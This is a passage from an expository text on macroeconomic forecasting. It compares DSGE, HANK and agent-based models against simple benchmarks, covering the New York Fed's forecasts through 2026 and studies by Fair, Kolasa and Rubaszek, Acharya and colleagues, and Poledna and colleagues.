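A forecast can be less accurate than another and still improve it when the two are combined. Suppose growth is the sum of two independent influences, with variances of 1 and 0.5, and noise with a variance of 1. A forecaster who sees only the larger influence has an RMSE of 1.22, and one who sees only the smaller has an RMSE of 1.41. Adding their forecasts together lowers the RMSE to 1.00.

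Fair (2018), in *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, used a regression that detects this, which Fair and Robert Shiller had proposed in 1990. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in the logarithm of GDP over $s$ quarters, and let $A_t$ and $B_t$ be the changes that two models forecast at the start of that period. The regression is

$$\Delta_t = \alpha + \beta A_t + \gamma B_t + u_t$$

If neither forecast contains useful information, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both zero. If each contains useful information the other lacks, both coefficients are nonzero. If $\beta$ is positive and $\gamma$ is zero, anyone who has the first forecast can ignore the second.

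Fair applied the test to four sets of DSGE forecasts. They came from Maik Wolters, from Kolasa, Rubaszek and Skrzypczyński, from Edge and Gürkaynak, and from economists at the New York Fed, whose model adds financial frictions. All used the Smets-Wouters model or a close relative. The rival forecasts used only past values. For GDP, Fair split output into ten components such as exports and spending on services, forecast each from its own past four quarters, and added them up. For the price level, Fair used a single autoregression. The coefficients two quarters ahead were:

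| Forecasts | GDP: DSGE | GDP: past values | Prices: DSGE | Prices: past values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters, 1984–2002 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Kolasa and others, 1994–2008 | 0.66 | 0.52 | −0.52 | 1.06 |
| Edge and Gürkaynak, 1992–2010 | 0.52 | 1.10 | −0.32 | 1.00 |
| New York Fed, 1992–2016 | 1.12 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.61 |

For GDP, the DSGE coefficient was significant in all four sets and at every longer horizon except three years, where it fell just short of significance. The coefficient on past values was significant and positive only at two quarters in the Edge and Gürkaynak set. The restrictions that theory places on past values therefore seem to add information about growth. However, the coefficient of 0.33 on Wolters's forecasts suggests that their movements were about three times too large.

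The DSGE forecasts did not help predict prices. In two of the sets their coefficients were negative, so for a given autoregressive forecast, a higher DSGE forecast went with lower prices. A forecaster could have used this information only by adjusting in the opposite direction from the model, which few would have dared to do beforehand.

Fair also examined the New York Fed forecasts for parts of GDP. Two years ahead, the DSGE model was informative about consumption, and past values added nothing. But at two and four quarters ahead, the model added nothing about investment, although much of its theory concerns investment.

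The four sets overlap in time and use nearly the same model, so they are less independent than they look. The New York Fed forecasts also used survey expectations of interest rates and long-run inflation, so not all of their information came from economic theory. The regression measures how much information a forecast contains rather than how accurate it is, because the constant $\alpha$ absorbs any steady bias. A forecast that is always 1 point too high can still get a perfect result.

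### The New York Fed's forecasts since 2011

In nearly all the comparisons so far, economists already knew what had happened when they chose the model. Forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York provide a better test because they were made before the outcomes were known. The bank's staff have used a DSGE model to produce forecasts for the Fed's policy meetings since 2011 and have published them since 2014. The model is a version of Smets-Wouters with financial frictions. The staff use its forecasts in their work, but they are not the bank's official forecasts.

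Cai, Del Negro, Giannoni and their colleagues examined a structural model's forecasts of the recovery from the financial crisis. The model was about as accurate as private forecasters, and its growth forecasts were notably better than the median projections of the Fed's policymakers. The researchers attribute this performance to the model's financial frictions, which implied a slow recovery.

Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The New York Fed DSGE Model*, then extended the comparison to mid-2023. They compared the model's growth forecasts with the Blue Chip consensus and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They compared its forecasts of core inflation, which excludes food and energy, only with the survey. Before Covid, the model was about as accurate as the professionals on growth and slightly worse on inflation. From late 2020, it was less accurate than they were on growth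 at long horizons, and the gap on inflation became much larger. Both the model's and the professionals' forecasts deteriorated, with RMSEs at least doubling except at very short horizons.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. Its forecasts always predate the professional ones, and the professionals in the survey usually had one more quarter of data. This made an enormous difference at the start of the pandemic, when Blue Chip forecasts from early April 2020 were compared with model forecasts from late January. Del Negro and colleagues therefore also report results without the second and third quarters of 2020. The professionals also have an advantage because their forecasts are averages or medians of many people's forecasts, which are usually more accurate than any one person's.

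The extra quarter of data may explain the small gap on inflation before Covid, since inflation in one quarter is a good predictor of inflation in the next. It seems less likely to explain the much larger gap afterwards.

#### Changes to the model in 2020

In spring 2020 the staff added temporary shocks to the model, affecting productivity, households' patience and their willingness to work, because a pandemic lockdown does not resemble an ordinary recession. They then built three scenarios and took a weighted average. Del Negro and colleagues gave a weight of 65% to a temporary lockdown, 25% to a lasting shortfall in demand, and 10% to a lockdown followed by an ordinary business cycle, based loosely on professional forecasters' views.

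Later that year the Fed announced it would aim for 2% inflation on average, allowing periods above 2% to make up for periods below. The staff replaced the model's estimated policy rule with one that fitted the announcement. They also assumed that households and firms would adjust to the new rule gradually, because otherwise the model exaggerated its immediate effects. Being able to replace the rule was an advantage over a VAR, which has no policy rule. But the published forecasts now depended on the staff's judgement as well as the model.

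The June 2020 forecasts were too pessimistic. The economy recovered faster than the model predicted, and the model's inflation forecasts were even lower than those of professional forecasters and policymakers, partly because of the weight on the pessimistic scenarios.

#### Temporary inflation and the soft landing

By December 2021 inflation had risen sharply. The model forecast that it would soon fall, as did most professional forecasters, and both were badly wrong. The model's mistake came from its equation for inflation, which in simplified form is

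$$\pi_t = \kappa\,mc_t + a\,\pi_{t-1} + b\,E_t[\pi_{t+1}] + \lambda_t$$

Here $mc_t$ is firms' costs, $E_t[\pi_{t+1}]$ is expected inflation, and $\lambda_t$ is a cost-push shock, which covers whatever the other terms don't explain. According to the model, cost-push shocks accounted for almost all of the surge, though they had historically caused only about 20% of the variation in core inflation. In past data these shocks had faded quickly, so the model forecast that the new ones would too.

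An inflation forecast depends heavily on how long shocks are assumed to last. For example, if a hypothetical shock adds 4 points to inflation and 70% of it survives each quarter, just under 1 point remains after a year. If 90% survives, 2.6 points remain. The data before 2021 contained few shocks like those of the pandemic, so they offered little evidence of how long such shocks last. Del Negro and colleagues suggest that the pandemic shocks were more persistent than earlier ones, or that the model missed the effect of government payments to households because it contains only one representative household. The war in Ukraine added a further shock.

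The model predicted growth in 2022 more accurately than professional forecasters and policymakers did. They expected strong growth, while the model predicted that the stimulus from low interest rates would wear off.

Then in June 2022, with the Fed raising interest rates quickly, the model forecast a fall in economic activity, ruling out a "soft landing", in which inflation comes down without a recession. Activity did not fall. In the model's later estimates, the economy's strength came partly from higher productivity but mostly from financial conditions that were easier than it had predicted.

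A DSGE model's explanation of why its forecast failed is weak evidence for the model. If the model has as many shocks as data series, economists can choose shocks that reproduce any past outcome, so they can always find such an explanation. It is informative only if the same shocks help to forecast what happens next.

Del Negro and colleagues give the model "a passing grade" and call forecast accuracy an important test of a model's realism. The grade seems fair for growth and generous for inflation. The claim about realism is harder to reconcile with the simulations by Minford and colleagues, in which badly misspecified models won forecasting comparisons. Matching professional forecasters' accuracy is a good reason to consult the model's forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence that the model correctly describes how the economy works.

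### Forecasts for 2024 to 2026

The formal comparison ends in mid-2023, but the New York Fed has continued to publish forecasts on its blog. *The New York Fed DSGE Model Forecast* (Liberty Street Economics, December 2023) predicted growth of 1.2% and core inflation of 2.2% for 2024. A year later, with most of the data in, Liberty Street Economics (2024) estimated them at 2.6% and 2.7%. Applying the no-change rule to the earlier edition's estimates for 2023 would have given 2.6% and 3.4%, which was right about growth and slightly further off than the model on inflation. One year is weak evidence, and the strength of the economy surprised professional forecasters as well.

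The forecasts for 2026 went wrong in the same direction. In March Liberty Street Economics (2026) reported that the economy had again been more resilient, and inflation more persistent, than the model had predicted in December. In June Liberty Street Economics (2026) raised the inflation forecast again. For comparison, Athreya (2026), in *The U.S. Economy*, summarised the latest data and private forecasts in October:

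| Date | Growth in 2026 | Core inflation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, December 2025 | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Model, March 2026 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Model, June 2026 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Latest evidence, October 2026 | about 2.1% (private forecasts) | 3.0% (year to August) |

The model attributed the stronger growth mainly to shocks that raised investment, which the staff link to spending on AI. It attributed the higher inflation to cost-push shocks, which may reflect tariffs and, by June, energy prices. No model could have been expected to predict all of these shocks, and the staff produced the March forecasts before the war with Iran began. But the June forecast again predicted that the cost-push shocks would disappear by the end of the year, and that core inflation would fall to 1.8% in 2027. The same reasoning failed in 2021, and it is too early to tell whether it will work better this time.

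Growth has repeatedly exceeded the model's forecasts since 2022. Hendry's analysis would lead us to expect repeated errors in one direction after a shift in average growth, though a run of favourable shocks could produce the same pattern. An intercept correction might have reduced the errors.

The model's margins of error were wide enough to cover most of these misses. In December 2023 it gave a 68% probability that growth in 2024 would be between −3.8% and 6.2%. That range includes both a severe recession and an exceptional boom, so it was too wide for a finance ministry to use in planning a budget.

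## Two refinements tested: financial frictions and unequal households

The financial frictions in the New York Fed's model make firms with weak balance sheets pay more to borrow. HANK models instead replace the single representative household with many unequal ones. Both additions describe real features of the economy. Financial frictions greatly improved forecasts of the recovery after 2008, but the HANK model that New York Fed economists tested forecast consumption far worse than the Smets-Wouters model did.

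### How a financial friction prolongs a slump

In the original Smets-Wouters model, a firm's own wealth doesn't affect what it pays to borrow. Economists usually add this effect with the "financial accelerator", which Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist published in 1999. In this mechanism, entrepreneurs buy machinery partly with their own money and partly with bank loans. Some have bad luck and can't repay, and the bank must then pay for an audit before it seizes what is left. Banks cover these costs by charging a premium over the safe interest rate. The premium rises when borrowers have less of their own money at stake, because more of them will default.

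Suppose a firm owns machinery worth 100 and owes 50, so its net worth is 50. If machinery prices fall by 10%, its net worth falls by 20%, to 40. If the premium it pays to borrow is 2% times the ratio of its debt to its net worth, the premium rises from 2% to 2.5%. Firms then buy less machinery, which lowers the price again. If this second fall takes another 2 off the value of the firm's machinery, its net worth drops to 38 and the premium rises to 2.6%.

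The premium stays high until firms rebuild their net worth. A firm that saves 2 a year from its profits would need six years to get from 38 back to 50. A financial shock can therefore hold back investment long after the shock has ended.

### The recovery after the financial crisis

The New York Fed's staff added this mechanism in 2010. They also began to use data on the credit spread, which is the gap between the yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and US Treasury bonds. This spread roughly measures the premium in the model. Cai, Del Negro and colleagues (2018), in *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery*, examined the forecasts the staff produced from March 2011 to March 2016.

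Early in 2011, the Fed's policymakers expected growth to exceed 4%, since the economy had recovered quickly from earlier deep recessions. The model predicted a slow recovery, which was much closer to what happened. It forecast growth more accurately than the policymakers did at two years and beyond, but slightly less accurately for the current year. The policymakers forecast inflation better up to two years ahead and slightly worse after that.

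The model forecast growth as accurately as the Blue Chip consensus from one to eight quarters ahead, but little of its accuracy at one quarter can be credited to the model itself, because the staff replaced its estimate of current growth with their own judgement.

To test whether the friction was responsible, Cai and colleagues reconstructed forecasts for 21 dates from April 2011 to April 2016, with and without it. The version with the friction was about as accurate as the Blue Chip consensus, while the original Smets-Wouters model was considerably worse, especially on growth. The version with the friction also used survey data on long-run inflation expectations, so they tried adding only those data to the original model. It still forecast growth just as badly, so the friction and the spread data are the likely cause of the improvement.

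The models' forecasts differed because the models attributed the recession to different causes. In the original model, much of the recession came from shocks that fade quickly, so it forecast a rapid rebound. When the rebound didn't happen, the model treated the miss as another temporary shock and forecast a rapid rebound again. In the version with the friction, almost all of the recession came from financial shocks, which lower growth for nearly three years.

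A staff memo from June 2011, quoted in Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018), already gave this explanation, attributing the weak forecasts mainly to "the negative headwinds from the financial crisis". The friction doesn't produce a slow recovery after every recession. When Cai and colleagues ran the model on data from April 1982, it forecast a very fast recovery, which is broadly what happened. In the model, that recession came from shocks such as tight monetary policy, whose effects fade sooner. However, the 1982 test used parameters estimated on data up to 2016, so it tests the mechanism more than forecasting ability.

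The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the original model. Cai and colleagues gave both versions the interest rates that private forecasters expected, which were near zero for years. The original model responds too strongly to promises of low rates, so these rates made its growth forecasts even more optimistic. Its forecasts improved without the expected rates but were still clearly worse than those from the version with the friction.

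Two simple methods, an autoregression with two past values and the average of past growth, forecast growth about as accurately as the model with the friction. The friction therefore corrected a mistake that a forecaster using either method would not have made. Cai and colleagues reply that nobody can use an autoregression to analyse policy or explain what is driving the economy. That is a fair defence of using the model, but the friction only made its forecasts about as accurate as the simple ones.

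The sample is also small, with only 21 one-quarter forecasts, all covering the same recovery. By the rough calculation used earlier for forecasting contests, a sample of that size can reliably separate two models only if their RMSEs differ by more than about 23%.

### Calm periods and crises

A friction that matters in a financial crisis may be useless or even harmful at other times. Kolasa and Rubaszek (2014), in *Forecasting with DSGE models with financial frictions*, tested this with US forecasts from 1990 to 2010. They built two extensions of a close relative of the Smets-Wouters model. One adds the financial accelerator for firms and two data series, business loans and the spread on those loans.

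The other version adds a housing market. Impatient households borrow as much as the value of their homes allows. If banks lend up to 80% of a home's value and its price falls from 100 to 90, the limit falls from 80 to 72. A household that had borrowed the maximum must repay 8, largely by spending less. This version uses four more series: house prices, mortgage loans, the spread on mortgages and investment in housing.

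Kolasa and Rubaszek treated the quarters up to late 2007 as calm and the 13 quarters from then to the end of 2010 as the crisis. The table gives each extended model's RMSE for forecasts four quarters ahead, divided by that of the model without frictions. A figure below 1 means the friction reduced forecast error.

| | Firm friction, calm | Housing friction, calm | Firm friction, crisis | Housing friction, crisis |
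|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.83 | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Consumption | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Investment | 1.02 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Hours worked | 0.76 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Prices | 1.18 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
| Interest rate | 1.20 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.93 |

Neither friction helped consistently in calm years. In the crisis, the housing friction improved the forecasts of everything except prices, but the price forecasts became three times as inaccurate. The firm friction had mixed results. Kolasa and Rubaszek suggest that the housing version did well because its extra data described the market where the crisis began.

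Even in the calm years, the housing version's forecasts of output a year ahead were on average 1.9 points lower than those of the model without frictions, and they proved too low. In the crisis they were 2.5 points lower, so about three-quarters of that gap was the housing version's usual tendency to forecast low, which happened to help in a deep recession. At one quarter ahead, the gap between the two models' forecasts grew from 0.4 points in the calm years to 0.9 in the crisis, which is better evidence that the housing data gave a useful warning.

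The original model makes it costly for firms to change investment quickly, which keeps its investment forecasts smooth. When Kolasa and Rubaszek added the firm friction and re-estimated the model, this cost came out much lower, because the friction itself partly limited swings in investment. Investment forecasts for the next few quarters then unexpectedly became too volatile. In the crisis, their RMSE one quarter ahead was 55% higher than without the friction, although two years ahead it was 16% lower.

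Adding frictions also made the models' margins of error wider in calm years, when they were already too wide.

These results are sensitive to details of the work. The first draft, Kolasa and Rubaszek's *Forecasting with DSGE models with financial frictions* (2013), covered the same years and the same kinds of friction but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, with the firm friction tending to improve the central forecasts and the household friction tending to worsen them. Their journal version, *Forecasting using DSGE models with financial frictions* (2015), kept the revised result. The later versions are the better guide, but a ranking that reversed within about a year of revisions is weak evidence about which friction forecasters should choose. The claim that frictions help mainly in crises is safer, since *Expectation Formation, Financial Frictions, and Forecasting Performance* found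 the same pattern in a separate test.

#### The friction or the spread data?

Each of these extended models adds both a new mechanism and new data, so the comparisons cannot fully separate their effects. Credit spreads could help forecasts even without the financial accelerator, because investors change bond prices as soon as they expect more defaults, while the first GDP figures appear weeks after a quarter ends. In early January, for example, a forecaster has the spread for October to December but no GDP figure for those months.

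Cai and colleagues let their models use this latest quarter of financial data. Kolasa and Rubaszek stopped all their data at the same quarter, so their firm-friction model could not benefit from the early warning. They note that in Del Negro and Schorfheide's work on the Great Recession, the same friction helped most when the forecasts used the interest rates and spreads already available. This difference in data may explain part of the disagreement about the firm friction. The periods also differ. Kolasa and Rubaszek's crisis forecasts include the collapse itself, while those of Cai and colleagues start in 2011, when forecasters mainly had to predict how slow the recovery would be.

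A cleaner test would add the credit spread to a model without the friction, such as a small VAR. If the VAR predicted the slow recovery equally well, the accuracy would be due to the spread data. If it didn't, the theory would have improved the forecast through its account of how long the effects of a high spread last.

### Replacing one household with many

In a standard DSGE model, one household stands for the whole population. It compares spending now with spending later, and a higher real interest rate persuades it to wait. In simplified form, with constants left out, its consumption follows

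$$c_t = E_t[c_{t+1}] - s\,(i_t - E_t[\pi_{t+1}])$$

where $i_t$ is the interest rate, $\pi$ is inflation and $s$ measures how willing the household is to postpone spending. A temporary change in income barely affects this household, because it can save or borrow to keep its spending steady.

A HANK model drops this equation for total consumption. Each household decides how much to spend given its cash and other liquid savings $b$, its illiquid wealth $k$ and its productivity at work $h$. Total consumption is the sum over all households:

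$$C_t = \int c_t(b, k, h)\, d\phi_t(b, k, h)$$

where $\phi_t$ describes how many households are in each situation. Unlike the households in most agent-based models, these still optimise, but they face risks to their income that they cannot insure against.

The change can make a large difference to predicted spending. Suppose the government gives every household the same one-off payment, for a total of 100. A representative household might spend 5 of it in the first year. If 30% of households instead live hand to mouth and spend all they receive, while the others spend 5%, total spending rises by 33.5. It would rise by the full 100 if only the hand-to-mouth households got the money. Total consumption therefore depends on how wealth is distributed, and a model with one household can't represent that effect.

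### The forecasting test

In *Estimating HANK for Central Banks* (2023), Acharya, Chen and colleagues ran what they believe was the first out-of-sample test of a HANK model's forecasts. They chose a model by Bayer, Born and Luetticke because it contains most of the shocks and frictions that help the Smets-Wouters model fit the data. In this model, only 9.5% of households can buy or sell illiquid wealth in a given quarter, so even some rich households have little cash and spend what they earn.

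The researchers re-estimated both models for each of the 80 quarters from 2000 to 2019 and forecast one to seven quarters ahead. This takes a lot of computation for a HANK model, because the computer has to track how wealth is distributed across households. They saved time by starting each quarter's estimation from the results for a neighbouring quarter.

They report that the HANK model's consumption-growth errors were roughly two to six times those of Smets-Wouters, with the largest gap at four quarters. They had expected it to do best on consumption, where the two models differ most. Its output forecasts were also much worse, largely because consumption is the biggest part of output. Its investment forecasts were similar at short horizons and worse at medium ones, and its inflation forecasts were about equally accurate.

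Errors this large suggest that the HANK model forecast booms and slumps in consumption that never happened. A forecaster who always predicts average growth has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of growth. If Smets-Wouters did about that well, a model with twice the RMSE and forecasts unrelated to the outcomes must have predicted swings in consumption about 1.7 times as large as the real ones.

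Acharya and colleagues also tested whether data on inequality improved the forecasts. One version used the seven Smets-Wouters series, and another added four more: the shares of wealth and income going to the top 10%, a measure of how progressive taxes are, and an estimate of the risk to individual incomes. The two versions' forecast errors were almost indistinguishable.

### Why the HANK model forecast badly

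Acharya and colleagues suspect that a main reason is calibration. Many parameters affect a HANK model's steady state, the distribution of income and wealth to which the economy returns when there are no economy-wide shocks. They include households' patience, their dislike of risk, the size of shocks to their earnings and the extra interest they pay on debt. Each time one of these values changes, the computer must solve for the whole distribution again, which is extremely slow. Bayer and colleagues therefore fixed these parameters and estimated only those that leave the households' decision problem unchanged.

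So the data could not correct the part of the model that was supposed to improve the consumption forecasts. In the example above, 30% of households lived hand to mouth. If the true share were 15%, a payment of 100 would raise spending by about 19 instead of 33.5. An economist who fixed the share at 30% would keep making this error no matter how much data arrived. A HANK model also depends on many such values being right at the same time.

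Another explanation is that HANK models are less mature. Economists spent about a decade adjusting representative-household models before they forecast well, and some of the features that helped have little support in theory. One is habit persistence, the assumption that people want to keep spending close to what they are used to, which makes consumption respond gradually to news. This HANK model leaves out habit persistence, and Acharya and colleagues say it may be difficult to add. If its absence caused the false swings in consumption, we can learn little from the test about whether unequal households are useful.

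The estimates also depended on the algorithm used to find them. On the same data, the estimated cost of adjusting investment was 0.8 with one algorithm and 3.5 with another. The researchers used the second set of estimates for the main comparison because it forecast better, but a poor search for the best parameters may still explain some of the remaining errors.

Bayer and colleagues had, however, found that the HANK model fitted the seven macroeconomic series better than their own representative-household version. They measured fit by the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the data before anyone estimates its parameters. This is also a kind of forecasting score, because it equals the product of the probabilities the model gives to each quarter's data using only earlier quarters. The modellers knew the whole history when they calibrated the model, so this is not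 a clean test. Still, it suggests that the gap with Smets-Wouters comes at least partly from differences between the two models other than unequal households.

The test also covers just one HANK model, in a June 2022 version that its authors have since changed. Acharya and colleagues used revised data and subtracted each series' average over the whole sample, including years that a real forecaster would not yet have seen. This helped both models and removed the need to predict average growth and inflation, a source of many of the worst errors in practice, so the results show how well the models forecast movements around a known average.

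#### A later check on the same model

Huber, Koop and Matthes (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate VARs*, tested a published version of the Bayer model without comparing forecasts. They used a statistical model to estimate how the US economy and the distribution of earnings respond when the Fed unexpectedly raises its interest rate by about 0.2 percentage points, then compared those responses with the ones in the HANK model.

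The HANK model was good at describing inequality. In both the estimates and the model, low earnings rose slightly at first and high earnings fell, by similar amounts. But it was poor at describing the whole economy:

| Response to a 0.2-point rate rise | Estimated from data | HANK model |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate fall in output | 0.08% | 0.20% |
| Immediate fall in inflation | 0.11 points | 0.25 points |
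| Five quarters later | Near the low point | Mostly over |

The model's economy reacts too strongly and recovers too soon, which fits the idea that the forecasting problem lies in the timing of its responses. Huber and colleagues point to a possible remedy from Auclert and co-authors, in which households are slow to update their expectations. Total spending then responds gradually, while individual households still spend a windfall quickly. No one has yet tested whether this would fix the forecasts, and a further reason for caution is that Huber and colleagues could not compare the model's distribution of consumption with the data.

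### When an added mechanism is worth its cost

In Kolasa and Rubaszek's results for output four quarters ahead, the housing friction raised the mean squared error by 2.1 in calm quarters and lowered it by 10.7 in the crisis. It therefore improves average accuracy only if at least 16% of forecasts fall in a crisis. The share in their sample was also 16%, so the models with and without the friction were almost equally accurate over the whole period, with RMSEs of about 2.3. A forecaster who expects a crisis like 2008 only once in several decades would do better without the housing friction, unless they can switch or reweight the models when credit conditions worsen.

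The firm friction was useful after 2008 because it corrected a repeated mistake about how long the slump would last. Forecasters could also see the credit spread in time to use it, and estimate from the data how strongly borrowing costs respond to firms' debts. Adding more detail of this kind did not keep improving the forecasts. Cai and colleagues found that when the New York Fed later added long-term bond yields, productivity data and lasting shifts in productivity growth to its model, its growth forecasts became slightly worse at short and medium horizons and slightly better beyond about seven quarters.

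Inequality is less promising for quarterly forecasting, even if economists solve the calibration problem. The gain from adding a known variable is $b^2\,\mathrm{var}(x)$, so a variable with a strong effect can still add little if it hardly moves. Credit spreads can jump within weeks, while the share of wealth held by the richest 10% usually changes slowly. The series that Acharya and colleagues used also has only one figure a year. A HANK model is more useful when a government sends money to some households and not others, because the forecaster then needs to know who will spend it.

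## Simulating individual households and firms

HANK models let households differ but still assume that they optimise. Agent-based models drop that assumption as well. For years economists used them mainly to reproduce general features of economies, such as booms and crashes, and rarely to forecast. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Poledna, Miess and colleagues built what they believe is the first agent-based model that can compete with standard forecasting models. It simulates Austria at full scale, with almost 8.9 million people and about 600,000 firms in 62 industries.

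### One quarter in the simulated economy

The equations below come from *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model* (Hommes and Poledna, 2023), which adapts the model to the euro area. The Austrian version works much the same way.

At the start of each quarter, households and firms forecast total output and inflation with an autoregression that uses one past value, and they re-estimate its coefficients as new data arrive. They all use the same data, so their forecasts are identical. The simulation then adds random shocks to these expectations and to exports, imports, government spending, and growth and inflation in the euro area.

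Firms plan their output next. If a firm's customers wanted $D$ units last quarter, it expects growth of $g$, and it has $S$ unsold units in stock, then

$$\text{planned output} = D(1 + g) - S$$

With demand of 1,000, expected growth of 0.4% and 10 units in stock, the firm plans to make 994. It needs labour, machinery and materials in fixed proportions, so the scarcest of them limits what it can make. If it has enough workers for only 980 units, it makes 980. The firm also sets a price:

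$$\text{new price} = \text{old price} \times (1 + \text{cost pressure}) \times (1 + \text{expected inflation})$$

If its costs have risen by 1% relative to its price and it expects inflation of 0.5%, it charges about 1.5% more.

Before producing, firms look for loans and workers. They hire from the available applicants in random order. A single bank lends to a firm if the bank has enough capital and the firm does not have too much debt.

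After production, households, firms and the government buy goods, also in random order. A buyer is more likely to visit a seller that is large or has low prices. If that seller runs out, the buyer tries another, and if all sellers have run out, part of the buyer's budget goes unspent. Sellers may also end the quarter with unsold goods, which lowers their planned output for the next one.

The computer then updates every agent's income, debts and savings, and adds up GDP from the transactions:

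$$\text{GDP} = \text{consumption} + \text{government purchases} + \text{investment} + \text{change in stocks} + \text{exports} - \text{imports}$$

The next quarter starts from the new balance sheets. To make a forecast, Poledna and colleagues simulate the economy for up to 12 quarters, repeat this 500 times with different random draws, and average the results.

### Where the numbers come from

Much of the model comes directly from official statistics. Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, give the materials that each firm needs. The rest involves estimation or choice:

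| How the modellers set it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Official statistics | Numbers of people and firms, inputs per unit of output, average tax rates, share of income that households spend (about 94%) |
| Estimated from data since 1997 | Persistence of exports, imports and government spending; the central bank's interest rate rule |
| Regulation and banking practice | Bank capital of at least 3%, loans of up to 60% of the collateral's value, repayment of 5% of debt each quarter |
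| Assumed | How agents form expectations, how firms set output and prices, how buyers choose sellers |

The statistics fix the model's starting point exactly, including GDP and the size of each industry. But Austria's input-output tables usually appear four to five years late, and Poledna and colleagues used final, revised data, so nobody could have made their forecasts at the time.

### How accurate the Austrian model was

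Poledna and colleagues made forecasts from 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019. They compared these forecasts with those from an autoregression for each variable and from a Smets-Wouters-style DSGE model of Austria and the euro area. The table gives each model's RMSE divided by the autoregression's.

| | Agent-based, 1 quarter | Agent-based, 1 year | Agent-based, 3 years | DSGE, 1 quarter | DSGE, 1 year | DSGE, 3 years |
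|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Inflation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Household consumption | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Investment | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Interest rate | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.48 | 3.01 | 2.80 |

The agent-based model differed significantly from the autoregression only on inflation a year ahead, where its error was 1.5% smaller. The DSGE model was significantly worse on inflation one quarter ahead and on interest rates at every horizon. Its large advantage on consumption was not statistically significant.

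The agent-based model's GDP error three years ahead was 49% smaller than a VAR's, but that difference wasn't significant either. The VAR was also a weak benchmark, since the plain autoregression's error was about half as large.

The agent-based model and the autoregression probably forecast GDP so similarly because the agent-based model contains an autoregression. Its simulated firms use the autoregression's growth forecasts to plan their output, and they produce what they planned unless they run short of workers, machinery or credit. Poledna and colleagues point out that expected growth can then become self-fulfilling. Although the model simulates nearly nine million people, much of its forecast may therefore come from a single equation with one past value.

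The extra detail does let the model forecast individual industries, which an autoregression for GDP cannot do, but the results were mixed. Compared with a VAR for the industries, the model's error a year ahead was 8.5% smaller for construction, a significant difference, but two and a half times as large for real estate. Poledna and colleagues had expected poor results for real estate, because statisticians estimate much of that industry's output from the rents homeowners would pay for their own homes.

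### The euro-area model

Hommes and Poledna's version has about 340,000 households and 23,000 firms, each representing roughly a thousand real ones. Agents use a richer forecasting rule that includes interest rates, exports and government spending. The model also has a financial friction, a limit on each firm's borrowing that depends on the market value of its machinery, much as households' limits depended on house prices in Kolasa and Rubaszek's housing version.

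Over 2005 to 2019, this model's GDP errors were 30% smaller than an autoregression's at one year and 70% smaller at three years. The Smets-Wouters model's errors were 34% and 69% smaller. None of these gains was significant at the 10% level, and this time the autoregression was the weaker benchmark, with a three-year RMSE of 12.4% against 7.7% for a VAR. Hommes and Poledna say their model outperforms DSGE models. The results support this claim for consumption and interest rates six months or more ahead, and for inflation two and three years ahead, but not for GDP.

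They also tested forecasts that started in 2007 and 2008, with and without the financial frictions. Their figures imply these RMSEs for GDP, in percent:

| Model | 1 quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.72 | 3.66 | 6.35 | 7.99 |
| Agent-based, no financial frictions | 0.86 | 3.94 | 6.66 | 8.40 |
| Agent-based, with financial frictions | 1.14 | 3.88 | 4.29 | 3.77 |
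| Smets-Wouters | 1.03 | 2.99 | 3.96 | 4.05 |

The frictions made the next quarter's forecast a third less accurate but more than halved the error three years ahead. Similarly, a financial friction mainly improved the New York Fed's forecasts of the slow recovery. Some of the improvement from the frictions may come from the richer forecasting rule, because the version without frictions forecast inflation almost exactly as an autoregression would. The Smets-Wouters model, which has none of this detail, did about as well or better up to two years ahead.

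### Forecasts and scenarios

Some of the most impressive results for these models come from exercises in which the modellers supplied data from the period being predicted, so they are not true forecasts. Poledna and colleagues, for example, gave the Austrian model the actual path of exports, imports and government consumption. Its error in predicting GDP a year ahead fell from about 1.33% to 0.76%. But those three items are components of GDP, so part of the result was supplied rather than predicted. An autoregression given the same data was about as accurate.

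Researchers have also used these models to simulate the economic effects of Covid. Poledna and colleagues entered Austria's lockdown measures and estimated that the recovery could take several years, in line with what Austrian forecasting institutions expected. Hommes and Poledna entered restrictions for each industry in the euro area, and their simulation produced a deep recession followed by a fast recovery. To reproduce the lasting rise in inflation, they added disruptions to exports and imports and extra government spending. Such scenarios can help a finance ministry considering a lockdown, but they are weak evidence of forecasting ability because the modellers chose the shocks after seeing what had happened.

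The run that Hommes and Poledna started from data up to the end of 2006 is closer to a real forecast. They added no outside shock, but the simulated economy still went into a crisis, milder than the real one, at around the time the real one was at its worst. But this is a single episode, and they built the model after 2008, knowing it should be able to produce a financial crisis.

### A larger model for 38 countries

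*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) extends the Austrian model and applies it to all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The extended model adds a housing market, mortgages, several banks that can fail, and households that differ in age, income and wealth. It is less detailed in other ways, with 18 industries instead of 62 and one simulated agent for every thousand real ones.

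They also estimated seven parameters that govern how firms set output and prices. Nobody can write down the likelihood of such a model, so they ran it many times with different parameter values and trained a neural network to infer which values had produced each set of results. They then gave the network real data to get their estimates.

The test covered 20 starting quarters from 2013 to 2017. The table again shows errors relative to an autoregression:

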